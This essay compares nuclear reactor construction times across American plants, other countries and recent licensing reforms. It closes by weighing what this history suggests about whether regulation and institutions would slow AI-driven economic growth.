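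Inexperience is a less convincing explanation at Midland than at Zimmer. Consumers Power already owned two reactors, and Bechtel, which had built both, was among the most experienced firms in the industry. But Altman and colleagues point out that Bechtel had managed the earlier projects, and that Consumers took on much more of the management at Midland with few people qualified to do it. NRC staff had told the agency's advisory committee in 1982 that Consumers relied too heavily on Bechtel. Both criticisms could be right if Consumers had taken on responsibility for management but lacked the staff to check Bechtel's work. Altman and colleagues did not do a full study of Midland, though, and relied only on NRC records and interviews with NRC staff.

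### The NRC's study of construction quality

Congress ordered the NUREG-1055 study after major quality problems at five projects: Zimmer, Midland, Diablo Canyon, South Texas and Marble Hill, in Indiana. Between November 1982 and August 1983, study teams visited Diablo Canyon, South Texas and Marble Hill, and three projects with no known major problems: St. Lucie 2, Palo Verde in Arizona and Vogtle in Georgia. Each visit lasted five days. The team usually interviewed 40 to 60 people, from senior managers to craft workers, and read selected records, but did not assess whether the plant was technically sound. For Zimmer, the study used the Torrey Pines review.

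They concluded that the root cause of the major problems was utility managers' failure to control their projects. Poor craftsmanship mostly resulted from this, since good welders cannot do good work without the right drawings, tools and materials. The owners of Zimmer, South Texas and Marble Hill were all building their first reactors. One chief executive had called his reactor "just another tea kettle". Their inexperience did more harm because the boom in reactor orders had used up the supply of qualified contractors. A new owner could hire an experienced firm's fourth- or fifth-best team, or the best team of a firm new to nuclear work.

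Marble Hill's owner gave the concrete work to a contractor it knew from its coal plants. After inspectors found voids in the concrete and problems with the piping, the NRC stopped all safety-related construction in 1979. Full work did not resume for about two and a half years. In the meantime the owner hired experienced people and moved a senior vice-president to the site, and the NRC later gave the owner's quality program the highest rating. But the recovery came too late to save the project, which the owner abandoned in January 1984 because it could no longer afford to finish.

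Palo Verde's owner was also new to nuclear power, but it began by hiring people who had built reactors and asking them what had gone wrong elsewhere. Bechtel handled both design and construction, and about 60 percent of the design was complete when construction started. Construction went well. The utility then put a manager with only fossil-fuel experience in charge of operations. Start-up ran into problems, and defective coolant pumps added to the delay. The first reactor opened in January 1986, nearly ten years after its permit.

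Altman and colleagues also criticized the NRC. The agency had issued permits without checking whether applicants could manage a nuclear project. Its inspectors visited construction sites irregularly, concentrated on paperwork and seldom examined design. Marble Hill had no resident inspector until four months after work stopped.

The agency also set a higher threshold for acting on construction faults than on faults at operating reactors, because a plant without fuel poses no immediate danger. Inspectors reported separate problems for months or years before anyone recognized a general breakdown. By the time the NRC was ready to halt a project, crews had much more completed work to check or redo. In these cases, weak early enforcement probably caused longer delays than strict early enforcement would have.

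The NRC had a motive to blame utilities instead of its own rules, but Altman and colleagues acknowledged that frequent regulatory and design changes could overwhelm otherwise adequate managers. A more serious weakness is that the interviewers knew in advance which projects had failed, and it is easy to find bad management in a project that has already gone wrong. They were also studying quality rather than speed. They counted Vogtle as a success even though its first reactor took 130 months from first concrete to commercial operation, partly because the owner ran short of money and slowed the work for about 18 months.

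### How far management explains the differences

The fire guidelines that the NRC issued in 1976 forced Zimmer, Midland and Diablo Canyon to redo finished work, but not St. Lucie 2. Zimmer and Midland had received their permits more than four years before St. Lucie 2, and Diablo Canyon nine years before, so they already had walls and equipment in place, while major construction at St. Lucie 2 had not begun. Altman and colleagues were therefore only partly right when they argued that regulation could not have delayed the plants that were still unfinished, since St. Lucie 2 had gone through the same regulatory process.

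Comparing plants with similar start dates largely avoids this problem. South Texas received its permit only 17 months before St. Lucie 2 but took twice as long to open. Its owner, Houston Lighting & Power, had hired an engineering firm that had never designed a reactor. The permit arrived six to eight months earlier than either company expected, and construction began with less than a quarter of the design complete. Engineers had to produce drawings in whatever order the construction crews demanded. In 1980 an NRC investigation found that construction workers had threatened and harassed quality inspectors. The owner replaced the engineering firm the next year, and safety-related work did not resume until the fall of 1982.

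St. Lucie 2 benefited from a legal delay, while getting a permit early hurt South Texas. At both plants, the state of the design when construction began mattered more than a few months saved or lost in licensing.

Perry 1 is a less clear case because it had a newer type of boiling water reactor and containment, while St. Lucie 2 was close to a copy of a finished plant. Management therefore does not explain all of the 51 months between them. Florida Power & Light also managed its own construction, but so did the owners of Diablo Canyon and Marble Hill. The Energy Information Administration linked owner-managed construction to lower costs, but not to faster construction.

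These histories can explain how a delay arose and how widely outcomes varied, but they can't be used to estimate the average share of delay that management caused. Congress singled out the five troubled projects because they were notorious, and St. Lucie 2 was the fastest of its generation. EPRI's statistical work is more useful for averages. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, EPRI found that differences in regulation, deliberate delays and physical characteristics accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the variation in construction time among all nuclear plants, and it attributed the other 30 to 50 percent to management and uncontrollable events. That remainder may overstate the effect of management because it includes bad luck, but it could also understate it, since poor managers can make a new rule or a cash shortage more damaging than necessary.

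### Watts Bar 2 and the averages

Watts Bar 2 took 43 years to build, and work was deliberately halted for more than half of that time. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, began the reactor in 1973, stopped work in 1985, resumed in 2007 and opened it in 2016.

The seven reactors in the Energy Information Administration's group for construction starts in 1972–73 took an average of 131 months to build. Adding Watts Bar 2, which took about 516 months, would raise the average to 179 months. Adding it without its 22-year halt would raise the average only to 146 months. The median would change much less in either case.

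### The comparison with the 1960s

People who blame regulation can concede that some utilities managed their projects badly but argue that even the best-managed projects of the late 1970s took longer than those of the 1960s. If they are right, good management only limited the delays caused by changing rules.

Connecticut Yankee, one of the earliest commercial plants, received its permit in May 1964 and opened 43 months later. St. Lucie 2 took about 75 months, but it was a larger reactor, at 810 megawatts compared with 582. The Energy Information Administration's estimate of the effect of size implies that an 810-megawatt Connecticut Yankee would have taken about 54 months, which is still 21 months less than St. Lucie 2. The adjustment is rough because the agency based its estimate on later reactors, but size alone probably does not explain the gap.

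The reply is weaker for plants begun only a few years later. Florida Power & Light's Turkey Point reactors, of about 700 megawatts each, received permits in 1967 and took five and a half to six and a half years. St. Lucie 2 took six and a quarter years, which is also within the range of 60 to 80 months that EPRI found for plants with permits issued from 1966 to 1971.

But Turkey Point was the utility's first nuclear project. To build St. Lucie 2 in about the same time, the utility needed a proven design, a trained workforce and an unusually long period of planning. Without new rules, those advantages should have made St. Lucie 2 faster to build than Turkey Point. They may have saved roughly as much time as the rules added, but neither effect can be measured directly because no utility built a reactor with that much preparation in 1967.

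## Coal plants, reactors abroad and later American reactors

The same federal regulator oversaw all the American reactors of the early 1970s, so comparing them with one another can't show how quickly utilities would have built them under different rules. Comparisons with other plants provide a rough test of the rules' effect. Utilities built coal plants in the same economy without the nuclear rules, other countries built similar reactors under their own governments, and the American reactors begun in 2013 had a different kind of license.

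### Coal plants

American coal plants took an average of 58 months to build in the early 1970s and later took about 60, according to EPRI figures in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*. EPRI found that nuclear construction time rose over roughly the same years from between 60 and 80 months to about 120.

This comparison holds the economy roughly constant. Coal and nuclear plants drew on the same capital markets, hired from the same trades and served the same customers. If inflation, labor shortages and weak demand had slowed every power plant equally, they would have added about two months to a reactor's construction time. Most of the increase must therefore have come from something that affected reactors more than coal plants.

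That could still include the economy, because coal plants were exposed to it for less time. A coal plant begun in January 1970 and built in 58 months would have opened in November 1974, 13 months after the oil embargo of October 1973 began, and stopping work that late made little sense. A reactor begun in the same month and built in 132 months would still have had more than seven years to go when the embargo began. If demand weakened, a utility could also delay starting its next coal plant without adding to construction time, but it could postpone a half-built reactor only by slowing the work. Weak demand did lead utilities to cancel dozens of coal plants between 1972 and 1983, though fewer than half as many as reactors.

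Deliberate delays by owners averaged about ten months, according to EPRI. Subtracting that from the increase in nuclear construction time leaves roughly 30 to 50 months that neither those delays nor the general economy explains.

Coal plants also faced new rules in these years. Their construction cost roughly tripled in constant dollars between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of nuclear plants rose more than fivefold. Many of the later coal plants needed scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust gas. A scrubber is expensive, but it stands downstream of the boiler, so one crew can build it while others finish the rest of the plant. The nuclear rules on fire and earthquakes affected cables and pipes throughout the buildings, and they often came after crews had installed them. Evidently, a rule can add a lot to a plant's cost without adding much time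 if builders know about it in advance and can do the extra work in parallel.

Coal plants were less regulated than reactors, but they were also simpler and their construction was easier to manage, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of nuclear regulation.

### Construction times in other countries

Half of the world's reactors finished by March 2023 took 6.3 years or less to build. Ritchie calculated this from the International Atomic Energy Agency's database and other records.

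| Reactors | Construction time (years) |
|---|---|
| World, all reactors | Median 6.3, mean 7.5 |
| World, begun in 1990 or later | Median 5.7, mean 6.5 |
| Japan | Average under 5 |
| South Korea and China | Average under 6 |
| India | Average 10 |

American reactors begun in the early 1970s took eleven years. The Energy Information Administration counted from site preparation and Ritchie from the first concrete, which can easily make a difference of a year or more, but the gap between the American reactors and the world median is far too large for the starting point to explain.

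Like the American averages, the figures for recent reactors leave out unfinished plants. Ritchie found that every completed reactor begun since 1990 had taken less than 15 years. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland entered commercial operation weeks after the data ended, almost 18 years after its first concrete was poured. Flamanville 3 in France first supplied power in December 2024, after 17 years of construction. Two slow plants hardly change a median, but they show that long delays continued after the American plants of the 1970s.

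Foreign reactors used the same basic technology as American ones, but most other things differed, including wages, ownership, safety rules, the number of reactors on order and the dates of construction. South Korea and China built most of their reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island, so their engineers could design for the new requirements from the beginning. Ritchie also had no data on the time before construction, and in Japan, negotiations with communities near a proposed site could take longer than building the plant.

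Ritchie suggests that countries build quickly when they urgently need the electricity. South Korea and China had fast-growing demand, as the United States did in the 1960s. American owners slowed or cancelled reactors once demand weakened, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is hard to test, because a country with growing demand also orders more reactors, which keeps its suppliers and construction crews in practice.

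Ritchie found no clear relationship worldwide between a reactor's size and its construction time, whereas the Energy Information Administration found that larger American reactors took longer to build. Both findings can be right because a simple worldwide chart doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of country and date, and many of the largest reactors are recent Asian ones. The American estimate covered one country and adjusted for date.

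Fast construction can also depend on checks that miss defects. In 2012 and 2013 South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Control cables at Shin Kori 3, which was nearly complete, then failed a safety test, and the owner had to replace them. The reactor opened in December 2016, a little over eight years after workers poured its first concrete. It was slow to build for South Korea but faster than most American reactors begun in the early 1970s.

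### France and standardized designs

After the 1973 oil embargo, the French government committed to nuclear power. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 pressurized water reactors in a few standard series: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. Framatome supplied all the reactors. EDF acted as its own architect-engineer and reused the design of much of the rest of the plant as well as the reactor, which American utilities rarely did.

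EDF finished most of the 900-megawatt units in five to seven years, while American reactors were taking eleven. The later series took longer. Construction of Chooz B1, the first of the 1,450-megawatt units, began in 1984. The reactor first supplied power in 1996 and entered commercial operation in 2000. Its new computerized control system was difficult to develop, and France by then had more generating capacity than it needed.

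*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) concluded that French reactors became more expensive as EDF gained experience. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used better data from a government audit and found a smaller increase. It also found that costs fell when EDF repeated a design and rose when it moved to a larger one.

Construction in France slowed as reactor designs changed, even though the owner, the reactor supplier and the political system stayed nearly constant. Standardization seems to have helped within a series, but EDF lost some of the benefit each time it introduced a new one.

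Csereklyei and colleagues (2016) studied construction times across countries in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* and found that standardized reactors took less time to build. Their statistical analysis allowed for economic growth and oil prices, which simple national averages do not. The institutions that make standardization possible are harder to allow for. A country with one utility and many orders can repeat a design easily, but it can also keep experienced crews together and settle disputes between contractors quickly. Some of the apparent benefit of standard designs may come from those advantages.

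### The dispute over construction costs

Most research on nuclear construction before 2016 covered the United States and France. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

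Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected in a published reply that overnight cost leaves out interest, and therefore much of the cost of a long delay. They also thought that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends, and accused Lovering and colleagues of using data selectively. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2017), in *Cost overruns and financial risk in the construction of nuclear power reactors*, argued that the study by Lovering and colleagues neglected overruns and the risk they create for investors.

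Lovering and colleagues answered that interest depends on how a country finances its plants, so overnight cost compares the plants themselves better. That is reasonable for studying technology, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs to know the full cost, including interest.

The objection about interest does little to weaken the main conclusion. Interest adds most to the cost of plants that take longest to build, so including it would probably widen the cost gap between the United States and South Korea. The objection about data is more serious, because the argument depends heavily on South Korea's falling costs, and those figures came from the country's own nuclear industry.

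Neither side mainly studied construction time. But if costs rose at very different rates in countries with similar reactors, physics and engineering alone cannot explain the American experience.

### Decentralized government

In a cross-country study, Benson linked slower nuclear construction to political decentralization. He argues that when regional and local governments have real power, opponents of a plant have more officials to persuade and more permits to contest. The dispute over Shoreham is one example.

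Comparing countries holds reactor technology fairly constant, but countries with centralized governments often have other advantages. France had a single state-owned utility as well as a strong central government. Japan is formally centralized, but its prefectural governors have considerable informal power over reactors, and the country still built them quickly once work began. Only about thirty countries have built power reactors, so it is hard to separate the effect of decentralization from the effects of other differences between them.

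Benson's American results also limit how much local politics can explain. Nuclear plants took only about 8 percent longer to build in more liberal states, although American states differed much less from one another than the United States does from France.

### One license for building and operating

In April 1989 the NRC adopted rules that let a utility replace the two-step process with a combined license for both construction and operation. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court at first struck down part of the rules. The full court upheld them in 1992, and Congress wrote the combined license into law that year in the Energy Policy Act.

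The new process moved the main decisions ahead of construction. A utility could get an early site permit, which settled most questions about a location years before the utility chose a reactor. A vendor could have the NRC certify a standard design through a public rulemaking, after which opponents could not contest the design again at each plant. The combined license then approved a design for use at a particular site.

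The license also lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion the plant must meet. For example, a section of pipe may have to hold a specified pressure. When the plant has met every criterion, the NRC authorizes the utility to load fuel. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only by presenting evidence that the plant has not met, or will not meet, one of the criteria.

To prevent surprises, the certification rule made it harder for the NRC to impose new requirements on an approved design, unless they were needed for adequate protection or met another strict test. The narrow final hearing also made it much less likely that a completed reactor would sit idle, as Seabrook did. In return, utilities and vendors had to settle far more of the design before they started.

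The NRC issued combined licenses for 14 reactors at eight sites. The reviews ranged from just under four years at Vogtle in Georgia to almost nine at Turkey Point in Florida, although some applicants were in no hurry. Demand was growing slowly and natural gas had become cheap. Utilities started building only four of the 14 reactors and finished two.

### Vogtle and Summer

The four were Westinghouse AP1000s, two at Vogtle and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The table compares them with the first AP1000s at two Chinese plants.

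| Reactor | First concrete | Planned opening | Commercial operation | Months from first concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | April 2009 | 2013 | September 2018 | 113 |
| Haiyang 1, China | September 2009 | 2014 | October 2018 | 109 |
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | April 2016 | July 2023 | 125 |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | April 2017 | April 2024 | 125 |
| Summer 2 | March 2013 | 2017 | Abandoned July 2017 | n/a |
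| Summer 3 | November 2013 | 2018 | Abandoned July 2017 | n/a |

When Vogtle 3 received its license in February 2012, its owners expected to open it in 50 months. It took 137 months, making it 87 months late. Even the American reactors begun in 1970–71 were only 73 months late on average.

The main cause of this delay was that the NRC had certified the AP1000's design before Westinghouse finished the detailed drawings that crews needed to build it. New safety rules caused little of the delay. Certification settles how a reactor will stay safe but leaves much of the engineering undone. Utilities had also started building from unfinished designs in the 1970s, and the combined license did not stop them from doing so again.

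Westinghouse planned to save time by having factories build large modules of the plant for crews to join on site. A factory in Louisiana delivered many of them late, with defects or missing paperwork. Westinghouse and its construction partners also fought over who would pay for the delays. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and Vogtle's owners took over the project and hired Bechtel to finish construction. The Covid-19 pandemic later reduced the workforce.

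The license itself caused some delays. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that reinforcing steel in the foundation of Vogtle 3 did not match the approved design. The owners had to get the license amended, which delayed the first concrete by several months. Because the license fixed the design in detail, small changes were harder to make, and the owners needed well over a hundred amendments during the project. The NRC reduced the delays by letting crews continue at the owners' risk while it reviewed many of the requests.

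In 2021 inspectors found that crews had installed some safety-related cables too close together, and fixing this required extensive rework. The separation rules go back to the Browns Ferry fire, so the builders had known about them for decades.

The combined license largely prevented a wait for approval at the end of construction. In the summer of 2022, the NRC authorized fuel loading at Vogtle 3 within a week after the owners notified it that they had met all the criteria.

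Summer had the same reactor, contractor and type of license as Vogtle, and many of the same problems. A review its owners commissioned from Bechtel found that the schedule was unrealistic and the engineering incomplete. After Westinghouse went bankrupt, the owners decided they could not afford to continue and abandoned both reactors, having spent about $9 billion. Two executives of the lead owner later pleaded guilty to fraud over what they had told the public about the project's progress. Vogtle continued mainly because federal loan guarantees and the approval of Georgia's utility regulators allowed its owners to keep paying.

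The Chinese plants are an unusually good comparison because their reactor design is nearly the same. They also took more than nine years, in a country where reactors take less than six on average. Late design work and trouble with the coolant pumps delayed them. Vogtle took only about a year longer, despite a different regulator, different labor and an industry that had started almost no reactors for three decades. Most of the delay on the first AP1000s therefore seems to have come from building a new design before it was ready. But the American reactors should have benefited from the four-year Chinese head start, so the one-year gap probably understates the American disadvantage.

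Vogtle 1 and 2 had taken 130 months to build, so the new license, a standard design and much more stable rules cut construction time by only five months.

### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. It lowered fees for companies developing advanced reactors and required the NRC to make its reviews more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The order also required the NRC to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it by November 2026.

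The rules took longer than the order allowed. The NRC published its 553-page main proposal in early July 2026, more than four months late (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The first major change to reactor regulations became final only in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The change lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorized.

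Two later rules address causes of delay that critics had identified in the 1970s. Hearings on contested applications will now start during the staff's technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC expects to finish most of these hearings in about a year. In November the agency limited its independent safety committee's reviews to new kinds of reactor and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Ehrlich had estimated that ending compulsory review by this committee would save two or three months.

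Permit reviews were already getting faster before these rules took effect. The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in the first eleven months of 2026. Two of them show how much the reported review time depends on the start date used.

| Project | Application | Permit | Months from application | Review time the NRC reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 | 14 months |
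| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 | Under 18 months |

The shorter figures leave out the weeks between receiving an application and accepting it for review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) gives 14 months for the review of Clinch River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority plans a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor. Counted from the application, both reviews were much shorter than the average for permits issued in 1972 (35 months) or 1977 (39 months), but longer than the average for 1967 (ten months).

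Some of the improvement came from earlier work. The Tennessee Valley Authority already had an early site permit for Clinch River, obtained in 2019 after a review of more than three years. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, had discussed them with NRC staff for years before the application. Even so, Long Mott is good evidence that reviews have become faster, because it was a new type of plant for the agency and Martucci (2026), in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*, describes the pace of its review as a record for a contested case.

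### From permit to construction

Long Mott has a construction permit, but Dow, the chemical company that would use its electricity and steam, has not decided whether to go ahead with the plant. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Martucci reports that a final decision is unlikely before 2028. If Dow goes ahead, construction could begin late in the decade and the plant could start up in the early 2030s.

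Licensing is therefore probably not what is delaying Long Mott for now. If the NRC had issued the permit six months earlier, Dow would still have needed to finish the engineering, line up suppliers and decide whether it could afford the project. The Energy Department program that supports Long Mott began in 2020 and aimed to have its reactors running within seven years. The expected start has since slipped by at least three years, and X-energy and Dow did not apply for the permit until more than four years into the program.

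Both projects have chosen the older two-step process, so they will also need an operating license. This lets them get a permit with less of the design complete, but exposes them to the late changes that the combined license was supposed to prevent. Dow intends to have the design, equipment and materials in place before it commits most of the money. If it follows that plan, it will avoid one of the main mistakes at Vogtle and at many plants of the 1970s.

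A faster review can shorten total lead time by a year or two compared with the 1970s, but it doesn't directly shorten construction, which took most of the time at plants of that era. Nobody has yet finished a commercial reactor under the new rules, so their effect on construction time is unknown. Rewriting so many rules at once is also risky, because builders benefit from stable rules and a later administration could tighten them again while plants are half built.

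### Test reactors

The Department of Energy can authorize some test reactors without an NRC license. A second executive order of May 2025 set a goal for at least three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The department chose 11 projects for its pilot program in August 2025 and added a second program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, in 2026.

| Reactor | Program | First criticality |
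|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Pilot | Early June 2026 |
| Valar Ward 250 | Pilot | June 2026 |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Launch Pad | About July 1, 2026 |
| Aalo test reactor | Pilot | July 4, 2026 |
| Oklo Groves | Pilot | By August 6, 2026 |

Four reactors met the deadline, one more than the goal, and three of them came from the original pilot program. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to criticality, according to the Department of Energy (2026). World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that Unity took roughly 150 days. These construction results came much faster than many people in the industry had expected.

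These reactors are weak evidence of how long a power plant would take to build. Unity reached criticality at zero power, meaning the reaction produced almost no heat. Aalo, Antares and Valar did the same. Passing this test does not show that a reactor can run at full power, carry away heat for months or generate electricity. Unity's developer still has to test it at full power. The planned commercial version would produce about 1 megawatt, compared with more than 1,100 for Vogtle 3.

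The fastest projects are also unrepresentative. By early August 2026, four of the original 11 had reached criticality. Deep Fission, which plans to put reactors in boreholes a mile deep, broke ground in December 2025 but had only just completed the first step of the approval process, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

Small reactors have been built quickly before. Ritchie reports that Vallecitos, a California reactor that generated electricity, began operating 21 months after construction started in January 1956. American utilities ran into serious delays later, when they built many plants that were much larger, while the designs and rules were still changing.

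It could be years before small reactors supply a meaningful amount of electricity, according to experts cited in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026). Results for large reactors are further away. *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the administration wants ten large reactors under construction, with complete designs, by 2030, and plans to support them with $17.5 billion in loans. If a utility started one in 2030 and built it in the world median time of a little over six years, it would open in 2036.

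## Arguments over whether such delays would slow AI-led development

People who expect institutions to slow AI-led development can argue from this history that lack of knowledge didn't cause the delays. American engineers knew how to build a light water reactor in 1967 and knew more in 1974, yet construction took about three and a half years longer. By this argument, advanced AI would do little about the real obstacles, because it would mainly supply knowledge and skilled thinking.

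The argument that such delays would slow AI-led development is overstated. Many builders started with most of the drawings unfinished, under managers who had never run a nuclear project, and AI might relieve such shortages of skilled thinking. The argument is stronger for delays caused by hearings, lawsuits, referendums and late rule changes, or by owners running out of money or customers.

### What faster thinking would leave unchanged

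In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei considers what would still limit progress if AI were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects very fast progress, so his concessions carry some weight. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence gains little when something else is scarce. The limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. Nuclear power, along with supersonic flight and elevators, is one of his examples of technologies that worked but had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.

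Some invented numbers show how strong this limit could be. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of design and analysis and six years of hearings, deliveries and physical work, all in sequence. Then:

new time = thinking time / speed-up + time for everything else

If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes just over six years. Speeding up the thinking 1,000 times instead of 100 saves only 13 more days.

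Amodei expects the other limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might help reform the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives more weight to human imperfections and to existing institutions and laws. In terms of the formula, the disagreement is about how long "everything else" stays at six years.

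Some institutional delays are fixed periods that better analysis can't shorten. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to consider emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the results of their final-stage trial. The FDA must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest as a possible reason for the delay, but this rule explains at most about half of it.

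They also point out that a delay of a given length holds back more progress when technology advances faster. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a pause like the eleven-month one in reactor licensing after Three Mile Island would hold back as much progress as a nine-year pause would today. Institutional delay would therefore matter more, but governments would also have a stronger reason to end it.

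### Field tests, opponents and accidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even where the technology improves quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their diffusion through society, each of which has its own speed limit. Diffusion is slow where mistakes are dangerous, and it may require changes to organizations, social norms and laws. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that the effects will take decades to unfold.

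One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, according to a passage in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster change. Regulators enforce many of the safety limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but hospitals would have had good reason to test this tool even without a regulator. Someone would still have to field-test a better system, though it might pass the first time.

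*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists regulation as one of three obstacles between a new AI capability and its economic effects, along with building products and changing how organizations work. Exempting AI from regulation would leave the other two in place.

Leicht argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that a serious accident could turn politics against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power in the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries had strong civilian and military reasons to want nuclear technology. The American example is weaker than it sounds, because utilities had placed their last reactor orders in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The accident did bring new requirements for plants that were already half built, and a similar reaction could affect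 AI-led projects during construction.

Leicht also describes a case of obstruction that did not follow an accident. American dockworkers blocked a plan to automate ports, although rival countries had already automated theirs and the economic benefits were clear. AI threatens the jobs of many more people, and a good number of them are richer and better connected than dockworkers.

### Why governments might let AI through

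Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider how regulation could hold AI back. Governments could restrict the large training runs that produce new AI models, require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep developers from training on certain data. Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, by which they mean economic growth about ten times as fast as today's.

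Their main reason is the size of the incentive to develop AI. Advanced AI could offer a military advantage and enormous wealth, whereas a reactor offered a utility electricity that it could also get from coal. They therefore expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Governments cooperate to limit nuclear weapons, but the weapons have spread anyway because states want an advantage over their rivals.

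Their historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about a country that obstructs a technology within its own borders, as the United States did with reactors while France and Japan kept building them.

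Their conclusion also allows for long delays. They doubt that regulation could hold growth at historical rates for several decades, but accept that it might delay AI's economic impact. This is little help in judging whether a change will take five years or fifteen.

Erdil and Besiroglu also have a simple model of an economy in which AI can do some tasks cheaply and people must do the rest. If AI's input to its own tasks is practically unlimited, total output rises by this factor:

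increase in output = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks left to people, and ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. At ρ = −1, a value they consider plausible, the formula reduces to 1/f². If people must do 10 percent of tasks, output can rise 100-fold. The same formula applies to tasks that the law reserves for people. Output could still rise 16-fold if laws reserved a quarter of all tasks, and fourfold if they reserved half.

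So partial restrictions don't necessarily prevent very large gains. But the model assumes that people who lose their old tasks move into the reserved ones and get more of them done. That works for nursing or carpentry, but adding lawyers doesn't shorten a 15-day notice period. The formula also gives the size of the eventual gain but not how many years it takes. A more detailed growth model, *GATE* (2025), leaves out rules that would keep AI from doing the work of judges or lawyers, although its developers hope to add them. A forecast of fast growth from a model without such rules is not evidence that regulation would do little to slow growth.

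### Routes around the rules

Rivalry between states could lead governments to suspend their own rules. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China setting up special economic zones in 2028 to speed their military buildups. AI plans the new factories and labs, and governments waive regulations. The precedent is World War II, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

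Outside the zones, new medicines still move through the FDA at a speed the scenario calls "excruciatingly slow". A few months earlier, a leak about a dangerous AI system sets off a public backlash, subpoenas from Congress and foreign demands for a pause. In one of the two endings, a new oversight committee votes only 6–4 to keep using the system. Even forecasters who expect institutions to yield think the decision could be close. The scenario offers a plausible motive for governments to waive the rules, but it isn't evidence that they would.

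Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly robot factories could multiply. American manufacturers use about two dollars' worth of buildings and machines to produce a dollar of output a year, so the equipment could in principle reproduce itself in about two years. Forethought thinks round-the-clock work and management by AI could cut this to a year or less. It also notes that companies can build even very ambitious factories in under a year when they try hard enough. The calculation does not allow for permits. For an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, Forethought accepts that the pace would depend on regulation and on how quickly people adapt.

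Permits would slow growth a great deal if each generation of factories had to wait for them. Capacity that doubles every year grows 64-fold in six years, but only 16-fold if builders must also wait six months for permits before each doubling. Builders could avoid most of that loss by applying for the next permits while the current factories were being built, provided the rules and the plans stayed the same.

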